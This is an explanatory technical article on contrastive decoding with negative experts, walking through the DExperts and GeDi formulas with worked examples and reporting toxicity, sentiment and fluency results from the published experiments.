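# Contrastive decoding with a negative expert: subtracting a model trained on undesirable text

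## Next-token scores and what it means to subtract one model from another

Contrastive decoding with a negative expert steers a language model, the target model, as it generates text, without changing the model itself. It uses a second model, the negative expert, deliberately trained on undesirable text such as abusive comments, false statements or wrong solutions to exercises. At each step, the method compares the two models' predictions and makes a token less likely if the negative expert assigns it a higher probability than the target model does.

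The second model goes by several names. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, subtracted a model trained on toxic comments and called it an anti-expert. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, trained theirs on false statements and called it a "factually weak" model, or in one figure an "Evil LLM". The method is appealing partly because most research groups can't afford to retrain a very large model but can train a small one on a few thousand bad examples, and the subtraction needs only the large model's output.

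### How a language model picks the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "unbelievable" can be split into "un", "believ" and "able" (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use, which its developers fix before training.

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks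 for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "all" 44% of the time. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. A decoding-time method acts after the model computes the logits and before a token is chosen, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

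The logarithm of a probability, or log-probability, is often easier to work with than the probability itself. It is 0 for an event that is certain to happen and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely (the natural logarithm of 0.40 is −0.92). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of a whole text, called its log-likelihood, is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood from the first's gives a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the first model makes the text.

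Perplexity, which is computed from the same numbers, is the inverse of the probability a model assigns to a text, scaled for the text's length. For example, a model that gives every token in a passage a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4 on that passage. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Researchers often use perplexity as a rough test of fluency by measuring it on the steered text with another model. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. The test is rough because dull, repetitive text is also predictable. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

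Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller, more specific one. The objective can still be to predict the next token. A negative expert is a model fine-tuned on undesirable text, such as abusive comments from a forum. A positive expert is one fine-tuned on desirable text from the same domain, such as civil comments from that forum. Fine-tuning leaves most of what a model has learned in place. Zhang and colleagues rely on this to produce a weakened model that keeps most of the original's abilities but makes more factual errors. A negative expert that could no longer produce grammatical text would be a poor choice for subtraction, because the difference between the two models would then be mostly grammar.

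### The two formulas

Write z for the target model's logits, z⁻ for the negative expert's and z⁺ for the positive expert's. With a negative expert alone, the new probabilities are

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻).

With a positive expert as well, they are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

The number α is the contrast strength. At α = 0, both formulas give the target model's own probabilities, and larger values push the result further from the negative expert. Liu and colleagues obtain the first formula as a special case of the second by using the target model as its own positive expert, which replaces z⁺ with z. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses the same expression as its general definition of contrastive decoding.

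In terms of probabilities, the subtraction becomes a division. If p is the probability the target model gives a token and p⁻ the probability the negative expert gives it, the first formula assigns the token a weight of

p^(1+α) / (p⁻)^α,

after which one divides every weight by their sum so that they add up to one again. Another way to write the weight is p × (p/p⁻)^α. The target model's probability comes first, and a correction factor multiplies it, above one where the target model rates the token higher than the negative expert does and below one where it rates it lower. For the second formula the weight is p × (p⁺/p⁻)^α.

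Some papers subtract logits and others subtract log-probabilities. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) shows that the results are identical. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant, the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. This constant differs between the two models but is the same for every token within a model. Replacing logits with log-probabilities therefore shifts all the combined scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the output of softmax.

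O'Brien and Lewis keep the factor (1 + α) in front of z so that the strength of the contrast and the randomness of the sampling remain separate settings. Some versions leave it out. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the adjusted logits as z − λz⁻. If the two models agree completely at some position, so that z⁻ = z, the formula with (1 + α) correctly returns z. The version without it returns (1 − λ)z, which shrinks all the differences between tokens and makes the choice more random; at λ = 1 every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

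Both formulas work token by token, so the models need the same vocabulary, as *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. In practice, they tend to be a small and a large model from the same family.

### One question worked through

Zhang and colleagues use the question of how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award. The correct answer is once. The example below uses this question with invented probabilities and a vocabulary of three tokens. The target model gives the wrong answer a slightly higher probability than the right one, while the negative expert, trained on false statements, gives it a much higher probability. With α = 1, the weight of each token is p²/p⁻.

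| Token | Target model p | Negative expert p⁻ | Weight p²/p⁻ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.3375 | 0.23 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.0667 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0900 | 0.06 |

The weights add up to 1.494, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. "One" has moved from second place to a clear first because the target model assigned it a fair probability and the negative expert assigned it little.

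The effect of subtraction on a token depends on the ratio of p to p⁻, not on p⁻ alone. The negative expert gives "Two" a much higher probability than "Three", yet "Three" loses the larger share of its probability, falling from 0.15 to 0.06, while "Two" falls from 0.45 to 0.23. This is because the ratio is 0.60 for "Three" and 0.75 for "Two". *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in terms of logits. It studies models that describe images, where the subtracted logits usually come from the same model run on a corrupted input, but the same algebra applies. Subtraction raises the probability of token A relative to token B only if the gap between the two models' logits is larger for A than for B. If the gaps are equal, the relative probabilities of A and B don't change, and if B's gap is larger, subtraction favours B, whether or not B is true.

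A poor negative expert can make the ranking worse. If it had given "Two" 0.50, "One" 0.45 and "Three" 0.05, the same formula would have put "Three" on top with 0.37, although both models ranked it last. Dividing by a very small p⁻ produces a large number even when the token is a poor continuation. Many methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose probability under the target model is less than a fraction κ of the top token's (here any κ above one third would remove "Three").

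### Why a model and not a list of banned words

Most unwanted text consists of ordinary words, so forbidding certain words would not keep it out, although it would take less computation than subtracting a model. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, and "her" leads towards a scene of violence. A list of forbidden words could not include "her" and still be usable. Such a list could not block false statements either, because "Two" may be the wrong answer to one question but is the right answer to many others.

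A negative expert assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on all the preceding text, so it can penalise "her" after one opening and leave it alone after another. The size of the penalty also varies, whereas a word list either bans a token or allows it. A token that the negative expert rates only slightly higher than the target model does is lowered only slightly. However, nobody specifies what the negative expert penalises. It learns whatever sets its training text apart, including slang, subject matter and sentence length as well as abuse. A positive expert from the same domain helps because both experts will have learned the style of forum comments, so that style largely cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, and more of what remains is the difference between civil and abusive text.

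### Notation

From here on, α stands for the contrast strength and κ for the plausibility threshold. The papers use these letters in conflicting ways. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts a small ordinary model (an "amateur") instead of a negative expert, uses α for the threshold and has no letter for the strength. O'Brien and Lewis also use α for the threshold, and they use β for the strength. *MACD* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about video, uses α for the strength and β for the threshold.

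| Work | Contrast strength | Plausibility threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | α | κ |
| Liu and colleagues | α | none; a different cut-off |
| Li and colleagues | none | α |
| O'Brien and Lewis | β | α |
| Zhang and colleagues | β, placed on the target model | α |
| *MACD* | α | β |
| Shao and colleagues | β for the standard method, α for their own | α for the standard method |

Readers are most likely to misread the entry for Zhang and colleagues, because β multiplies the target model's part of their score, β log p − log p⁻. Raising β therefore gives the negative expert relatively less weight, and their β = 2 is the same setting as α = 1 here. O'Brien and Lewis also use κ, but for the coefficients on the logits.

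### From a score to a probability of error

The subtraction was designed for choosing tokens. A large gap between the two models' scores for a token also looks like a warning, but we need two ideas from statistics to judge whether the gap can be treated as the probability that the token is wrong.

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose it gives each of 100 answers an 80 percent probability of being wrong. If about 80 of them are wrong, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are, it overstates the risk of error, even if it ranks the answers perfectly from safest to riskiest.

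The base rate, written π, is the share of undesirable text among all the text being judged, before anyone looks at a score. Suppose a filter flags 90 percent of toxic comments and mistakenly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, it flags 90 toxic and 90 harmless comments, so half of its flags are correct. If 500 are toxic, the same filter flags 450 toxic and 50 harmless comments, so 90 percent of its flags are correct. Liu and colleagues trained their two experts on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, a base rate of about 10 percent, but the toxic share of a given model's own output may be different.

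The Rose example gives a reason not to read the resulting probability as the chance that an answer is correct. The wrong answer "Two" ended with a probability of 0.23 at α = 1, but it would have ended with 0.34 at α = 0.5 and 0.08 at α = 2. The two models and the facts about Rose are the same in all three cases, so at most one of these figures can be the chance that "Two" is correct, and the formula gives no basis for choosing one. The ratio p/p⁻ does not depend on α, but it contains no base rate. Can this ratio be turned into a calibrated probability that a token, or a whole answer, is wrong, and what information besides the two models' scores would that require?

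## 2020: Two conditioned language models used as a classifier of the next token

Bayes' rule offers one answer to that question because it combines a ratio of probabilities with a base rate. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), short for "generative discriminator", applies the rule to every candidate for the next token. A small language model computes two probabilities for each token, one under a label for desirable text and one under a label for undesirable text. The method then turns each pair into the probability that the text belongs to the desirable class if that token comes next.

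### Earlier methods: control codes and classifier gradients

The idea of labels came from *CTRL* (2019), in which Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a label, called a control code, in front of every training sequence. Most codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. A user can choose a code to set the style. After the prompt "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the code for reviews produced a customer's comment with a star rating. Such a model is a class-conditional language model, which gives the probability of a text given its class.

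Keskar and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to estimate which source a text resembles. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a source is proportional to the probability of the text under that source's code, multiplied by the source's prior probability. Using each source's share of the training data as its prior favoured the largest sources too heavily, so they gave all sources equal priors. Small changes in the text could change the top source. For "Global warming is a lie." it was the forum r/unpopularopinion, but without the full stop it was r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that these attributions do not measure whether a statement is true.

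Control codes steer imprecisely, because the model reproduces everything typical of a source and not only the attribute the user wants. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues tested this in *GeDi* (2021), the conference version of the 2020 paper. They gave CTRL the openings of book chapters and set the tone with its codes for good and bad Amazon reviews. Annotators judged that 27 percent of CTRL's continuations resembled Amazon reviews, and that 61 percent of the continuations from a class-conditional model fine-tuned on film reviews resembled film reviews.

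Another approach was to guide an ordinary language model with a classifier. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attached a one-layer classifier to GPT-2's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. Before each token, the method, PPLM, calculates which change to the hidden states would raise the classifier's probability for the desired attribute, moves them slightly in that direction, and repeats the step 3 to 10 times. The update also includes a term that keeps the predictions close to the original model's, so that the text stays fluent. On trigger phrases optimised to provoke racist output, PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6 to 4.6 percent.

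However, PPLM is slow. Ten updates take ten extra forward passes through the model and ten backward passes to compute the direction of each change. PPLM also needs access to the hidden states, which OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not provide.

### A class probability for every candidate

A classifier could instead score every possible next token by processing the text once with each one added. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, that takes 20,000 forward passes for every token generated. GeDi needs only two passes through its guide, because a single pass through a language model yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

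For the guide, Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on labelled text. In the toxicity experiments, the codes were "clean" and "dirty". The guide acts as a positive expert under one code and as a negative expert under the other, so the symbols p⁺ and p⁻ apply here too, although both probabilities come from the same set of weights. Each new token takes five steps:

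1. The target model gives every candidate token a probability p.
2. The guide processes the text so far under each code, which gives p⁺ and p⁻ for every candidate.
3. Multiplying p⁺ by the probabilities of all the earlier tokens under the desirable code gives P⁺, the probability of the whole text with the candidate added. The same product under the undesirable code is P⁻.
4. Bayes' rule turns P⁺ and P⁻ into a class probability C.
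5. The candidate receives the weight p × C^ω, and dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities.

With π as the base rate of undesirable text, the rule in step 4 is

C = (1 − π)P⁺ / ((1 − π)P⁺ + πP⁻).

Krause and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so they left out the base rate, which is equivalent to setting π to 0.5. The formula then simplifies to C = P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻).

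The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. At ω = 1, step 5 applies Bayes' rule, so if C is correct, the new probabilities are the target model's own, given that the text is desirable. Krause and colleagues used far higher exponents: 30 for sentiment and for GPT-2's toxicity, 90 for GPT-3's toxicity and 150 for topics. They also added a filter that ranks the candidates by C and keeps only the highest. In the toxicity experiments, it added candidates in that order until they held 20 percent of the reweighted probability.

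### How shared vocabulary cancels

A guide trained on film reviews gives film vocabulary a high probability under both of its codes. The table adapts a toy example from Krause and colleagues for the opening "The party was", with invented probabilities for the target model. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the earlier tokens and uses ω = 2.

| Token | p⁺ | p⁻ | Class probability C | Target model p | New probability |
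|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

"Cinematic" is the guide's most probable word of the four under the positive code, so text generated directly from the guide would soon turn into a film review. But the word is just as probable under the negative code, so its class probability is only 0.5, and its low probability in the target model keeps it rare.

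Subtraction with a positive expert weights each token by p × (p⁺/p⁻)^α, which cancels shared vocabulary in the same way. The two weights differ most for tokens that strongly favour the desirable class. C cannot exceed 1, so GeDi stops raising a token's weight once that class is nearly certain, whereas the ratio p⁺/p⁻ has no upper limit.

The cancellation also showed in the book experiment, where annotators rated how much each continuation resembled a book on a scale from 1 to 5. Text generated directly from the film-review model under its positive code scored 3.18. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, the text scored 4.18, compared with 4.45 for GPT-2 XL alone.

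### Certainty after a hundred tokens

Salesforce AI Research's *GeDi* (2020), a blog post about the method, illustrates the classification with the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!". The average negative log-probability of its tokens is 2.4 under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one, so each token adds an average of 0.5 nats (natural-log units) of evidence for the positive class. If the sentence has eight tokens, the total is 4 nats, which gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

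Over several paragraphs of text, the same addition produces extreme odds from very weak evidence. If the tokens favour the desirable class by an average of only 0.1 nats, each is about 10 percent more probable under that code. After 100 tokens the total is 10 nats, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and C is 0.99995. A candidate such as "awful", which is nine times as probable under the undesirable code, reduces the total by 2.2 nats but still leaves C at 0.9996. Even with ω = 30, the candidate loses only about 1 percent of its weight relative to a neutral token.

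Krause and colleagues found this problem in practice. Late in long texts, the candidates' class probabilities were all close to 0 or all close to 1, so they gave no useful signal.

If the computation kept full precision, the formula would hardly steer a text that had started well, because the candidates' class probabilities would all be near 1 and almost identical. In a text that had started badly, they would all be near 0 but could still differ by a large factor. "Awful" would have one ninth of the class probability of a neutral token. Raising that ratio to the 30th power would in effect ban the word, so the guide would outweigh the target model.

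Odds of 22,000 to 1 would be justified if both conditional distributions were exactly right, but they are approximations learned by a small model. For example, if the toxic comments in the training data tend to be about different subjects from the non-toxic ones, each token on one of those subjects shifts the odds a little, and these shifts add up in the same way as evidence of toxicity.

### What the repairs do to the number

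Both versions of GeDi divide the evidence by the length of the text. Write L for log P⁺ − log P⁻, the log-likelihood ratio of the text so far, and t for the number of tokens. The class probability becomes

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/t)).

In the 100-token example, L/t is 0.1 and C is 0.525. If "awful" comes next, it now loses about 27 percent of its weight relative to a neutral token, instead of 1 percent.

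After this change, C depends on the average evidence per token instead of the total. A text of 10 tokens and a text of 100 tokens that both average 0.1 nats per token get the same score, 0.525, although Bayes' rule with equal priors would give 0.73 and 0.99995. The change can also reverse the ranking of two texts. A text of 10 tokens averaging 0.3 nats scores 0.57 and ranks above a text of 100 tokens averaging 0.1, although it has 3 nats of evidence in total and the longer text has 10.

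Dividing by length also weakens the steering as the text grows. While C is close to one half, the weight p × C^ω is approximately p × (p⁺/p⁻)^(ω/2t). Subtraction with a positive expert gives the same weight at a contrast strength of ω/2t. With ω = 30, the contrast strength is 1.5 at the tenth token and 0.15 at the hundredth, which helps explain why GeDi needs large exponents. The filter is less affected because it ranks the candidates, and dividing by length doesn't change their order. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a later method called CAT-PAW, in which a small regulator adjusts the strength of control at each position.

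The first version of GeDi also had a scale s and a class bias b:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + sL/t))).

Training on labelled texts fits the scale so that the class probabilities match the labels. For example, a scale of 20 would turn an average of 0.1 nats into a probability of 0.88. The bias represents the base rate through b = log((1 − π)/π), and it can be learned the same way when the classes are uneven. Of all the repairs, fitting these two numbers comes closest to calibration. However, Krause and colleagues fitted the scale on complete texts written by people and used it on unfinished text from GPT-2.

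In one case they set the bias by hand, because their toxicity guide sometimes made GPT-2 XL stop in the middle of a sentence. They suggested that the guide could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic until it ended, so ending early was a way to keep it from becoming toxic. A bias of 2 in favour of the non-toxic class fixed this. That bias corresponds to a base rate of about 12 percent toxic text, but they did not choose it to match how common toxic text is. It also raised the non-toxic probability for every token, so they had to raise a threshold in the filter from 0.8 to 0.97. The filter kept all tokens above this threshold.

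### Training the guide as a classifier

A class-conditional language model has to learn far more than a classifier does. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the example of an attribute that depends only on whether the first word of a text is "The". A classifier needs to check only that word, but a class-conditional model also learns to predict all the text that follows, which doesn't affect the class.

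Krause and colleagues therefore added a discriminative loss in the first version, a penalty during training for putting a labelled text in the wrong class. The guide minimised

λ × (next-token loss) + (1 − λ) × (classification loss),

where λ = 1 is ordinary language-model training. They compared values of λ on film reviews and on two datasets that test logical relations between sentences. Values below 1 improved classification accuracy on all three, but lower values tended to worsen perplexity on held-out text. When they guided GPT-2 XL towards news topics, a separate classifier found the intended topic in 74 percent of texts at λ = 0.8, compared with 61 percent at λ = 1.

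The discriminative loss adjusts p⁺ and p⁻ to separate the classes, so they no longer simply estimate how often a token follows in each class of text. C may become a better class probability while p⁺ and p⁻ become worse language models.

For toxicity, the extra loss made little difference. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), annotators gave GPT-2 XL's text an average of 1.45. The average was 1.17 with a guide trained at λ = 0.6 and 1.13 with an ordinary guide, although the text from the former scored higher for linguistic quality. The conference version dropped the discriminative loss, the scale and the bias, and kept only the division by length.

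### Toxicity and speed

For the main human evaluation, Krause and colleagues looked for prompts that were not toxic themselves but often led to toxic text. They drew 32 continuations of each candidate prompt from GPT-2 XL and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations a toxicity classifier rated most toxic. Three annotators then labelled each new continuation, with the final label decided by majority vote.

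| Target model and decoding | Toxic, unguided | Toxic with PPLM | Toxic with GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sampling | 49% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 60% | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57% | not applicable | 21% |

Fluency hardly changed, falling on a five-point scale from 4.10 to 4.07 for GPT-2 XL with sampling and from 4.32 to 4.23 for GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the guide. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the 100 most probable tokens, so Krause and colleagues reweighted those and gave all other tokens a probability of zero.

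The prompts may make GeDi look more effective than it is. The classifier that helped to select them was trained on the same dataset of toxic comments as the guide, so they may favour the kinds of toxicity that the guide detects best. A larger test used 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web, and an independent automatic scorer. Krause and colleagues sampled ten continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that crossed the scorer's toxicity threshold. For non-toxic prompts, GeDi reduced this share from 25 to 4 percent, while PPLM reduced it to 15 percent. For prompts that were already toxic, GeDi reduced it only from 98 to 89 percent.

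GeDi was also much faster than PPLM. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 seconds with GeDi and 3.116 seconds with PPLM.

Another experiment tested the reweighting and the filter separately and together, using automatic toxicity scores on the 100 trigger prompts. The researchers tuned each version to a similar perplexity. The combination produced toxic text 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for reweighting alone and 24 percent for the filter alone. For sentiment, the filter alone did better than reweighting alone, producing the intended tone in 95 percent of texts compared with 86 percent. The filter uses the class probabilities mainly to rank tokens, so its success with sentiment is not evidence that those probabilities are calibrated.

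### A later test of fluency

Strong steering can make text less fluent. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GeDi to control the sentiment of text from GPT-2 Medium. The text had the intended sentiment 94 percent of the time, but its perplexity was 170 and annotators rated its fluency at only 2.60 out of 5. The direct subtraction of Liu and colleagues, which had outperformed GeDi at reducing toxicity in 2021, reached about the same accuracy with a perplexity of 52. Krause and colleagues had reported perplexities below 30 for GeDi, but with a larger target model and a sampling rule that excluded more of the improbable tokens.

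Zhong and colleagues trace the damage to the gap between words that carry the attribute and words that do not. In their example, the text so far is "The painting" and the goal is positive sentiment. "Good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so its class probability is 0.909. "Of" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, so its class probability is 0.375. "Of" fits the grammar much better, but raising both class probabilities to the 30th power would favour "good" by a factor of more than 300 billion.

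To fix this, they replace each of the guide's probabilities q with −1/ln q before combining them, which brings the two class probabilities to 0.667 and 0.46. With this change and a guide trained by a lighter method, they reached 97 percent accuracy at a perplexity of 27. The text is better, but the transformed values no longer follow Bayes' rule, so the result is harder to interpret as a class probability.

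## 2021: Subtracting a model trained on toxic comments

Liu and colleagues left out the class probability. Their method, DExperts, gives each token the weight p × (p⁺/p⁻)^α, which depends only on the three models' predictions for that token. It keeps no running total of evidence to divide by the length of the text, and α is the same for every token. Because the formula doesn't estimate how likely the text is to be toxic, the only argument for it is how well it steers.

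### Three models and a shortlist

The training data came from a public competition on detecting toxic comments, organised by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Several annotators had labelled each comment. Liu and colleagues put a comment in the toxic set if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic, and in the non-toxic set if none had. They excluded comments that only a minority had called toxic. The toxic set had 159,782 comments (about 10 million tokens), and the non-toxic set had 1,401,762 (about 92 million tokens).

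They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each set for one pass through the data. They made pairs of experts in three sizes, from 124 million to 774 million parameters. The largest negative expert took 97 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, and its positive counterpart took 14.5 hours.

The target model was GPT-2 Large, with no extra training. Each new token takes four steps:

1. All three models read the prompt and the text so far, and compute their logits z, z⁺ and z⁻.
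2. The method ranks the tokens by the target model's probability and keeps the smallest group from the top that holds at least 90 percent of the total.
3. For each token in that group, it computes z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), with α = 2.0.
4. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the method draws a token at random from them.

When α is 2.0 and the positive expert gives a token twice the probability that the negative expert does, the method multiplies the token's weight by four. Liu and colleagues chose 2.0 after looking at how toxicity and fluency changed with α.

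The shortlist comes before the subtraction because the experts could otherwise promote a token to which the target model gives very low probability, as happened with "Three" in the Derrick Rose example. The shortlist also means that if the target model gives one token more than 90 percent probability, that token is the only candidate, and the experts cannot change the outcome at any value of α.

### The main experiment

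Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They scored every continuation with Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity probability in the table is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Diversity is the number of different three-word sequences among a prompt's continuations, adjusted for length.

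| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Positive expert generating by itself | 0.464 | 41 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Negative expert only | 0.191 | 52 | 0.73 |
| Both experts, small | 0.118 | 38 | 0.83 |
| Both experts, large | 0.128 | 32 | 0.84 |

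The measure is based on the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt, so it is much higher than the share of continuations that are toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 2.9 percent of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, and 0.128 would mean about 0.5 percent. The true shares are higher if toxic continuations cluster on a few prompts.

Training a model on civil text did little by itself to reduce toxicity. The positive expert alone had a toxicity probability of 0.464, not far below GPT-2's, but using it together with the negative expert lowered the figure to 0.128. The experts could also be much smaller than the target model. The 124-million-parameter pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair, although the text was less fluent.

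Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic more often than GPT-2 and each of three other methods. They compared continuations of 120 of the prompts, with three raters for each pair. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10 percent more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. That gap looks modest next to the automatic scores, but the raters compared single continuations rather than the worst of 25.

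The same expert models worked with GPT-3 Ada. As with GeDi, OpenAI's interface limited the reweighting to the 100 most probable tokens, but the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

Very little training data was enough to reduce toxicity substantially. Liu and colleagues trained a pair of experts on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, which took about three minutes. Across 1,000 prompts, the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations averaged about the same with this pair as GeDi's 0.363, compared with 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2. More data reduced the average further. A group with its own definition of harmful language could therefore build a negative expert from a few hundred examples.

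Running the experts slows generation. A 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.19 with the small experts and 0.33 with the large ones. GeDi took 0.28 seconds and PPLM about 25.

### What the positive expert removes

Both the version with only a negative expert and the full version with large experts used α = 2.0 and the same negative expert, so the difference between them comes from the positive expert. Without it, perplexity was 52 instead of 32, and diversity fell to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast between the target model and the negative expert. Splitting the ratio in two shows why:

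p/p⁻ = (p/p⁺) × (p⁺/p⁻).

The first factor compares ordinary web text with civil comments, so it measures only how far a token is from the style of a comment section. The second compares civil comments with toxic ones, which is the contrast the method needs. A negative expert by itself applies both factors, and using a pair of experts removes the first.

The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect on three words at α = 2. The last two columns give the number that multiplies the target model's probability before the weights are scaled to sum to one.

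| Token | p | p⁺ | p⁻ | Negative expert only | Both experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1 |
| furthermore | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 16 | 1 |
| stupid | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two versions treat "stupid" identically. But the negative expert by itself also cuts "you" to a ninth, because commenters address each other, and multiplies "furthermore" by 16, because they rarely use it. Neither word has anything to do with abuse. Repeating such corrections at every token pushes the text away from conversational English and makes it less natural and more repetitive.

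### Steering sentiment

The positive expert mattered even more when the goal was a positive tone. Liu and colleagues trained one expert on 4,963 positive film reviews and another on 4,650 negative ones. They used the openings of sentences from the web as test prompts. They classed a prompt as negative if all 25 of GPT-2 Large's continuations were negative, and as neutral if 12 or 13 were positive. The table gives the share of continuations that a sentiment classifier labelled positive.

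| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50% | 0% | 29 |
| Negative expert only | 61% | 4% | 46 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58 |
| Positive expert generating by itself | 80% | 44% | 64 |
| Both experts, large | 94% | 36% | 46 |

After a negative prompt, subtracting the negative expert alone made only 4 percent of continuations positive, compared with 36 percent for the pair. Making gloomy words less likely still leaves many neutral words, which do not make a text cheerful. Toxicity is different because most text is not toxic, so a method can succeed just by steering away from abuse. This is why a negative expert alone did fairly well in the main experiment.

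Part of the gap may come from the settings, because Liu and colleagues used α = 3.2 for the pair and 2.0 for the negative expert alone. The positive expert generating by itself did best on negative prompts, but it tended to turn every text towards films and had the highest perplexity in the table. Reversing the sign of α swaps the roles of the two experts, so the same formula can increase an unwanted property.

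Liu and colleagues also tried to rewrite existing sentences in a different tone. They replaced the target model with BART, which can reproduce its input sentence. Steering towards a negative tone turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". Steering towards a positive tone turned a complaint about a restaurant with great food but rude staff into "A very nice restaurant", which mentions neither the food nor the staff. The experts were given only the new sentence generated so far, not the original, so they had no information about what to preserve.

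### Was it the formula that beat GeDi?

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate class probabilities, as GeDi does. DExperts clearly beat GeDi as released, but the two systems differed in more than the formula. GeDi's guide was smaller than the large experts, and Krause and colleagues had trained it on a different set of Jigsaw comments. GeDi also used its own filter and a repetition penalty, with settings that Krause and colleagues had chosen for greedy decoding, but the new experiment used sampling. The penalty may account for some of GeDi's high perplexity. Liu and colleagues also chose α by examining the trade-off for DExperts but left GeDi at its recommended strength.

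Model size was not the reason. With experts based on GPT-2 Medium, as GeDi's guide is, DExperts reached a toxicity probability of 0.125 at a perplexity of 33. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues also retrained GeDi's guide on the reviews used for their own experts, and it did 1 to 2 percent worse than the released version. They did not repeat this check for toxicity. They also did not run the same two experts through both formulas at a range of strengths, which would have isolated the effect of the formula. DExperts did better again in a later test by Zhong and colleagues, matching GeDi's control of sentiment at less than a third of its perplexity, but that test also compared whole systems.

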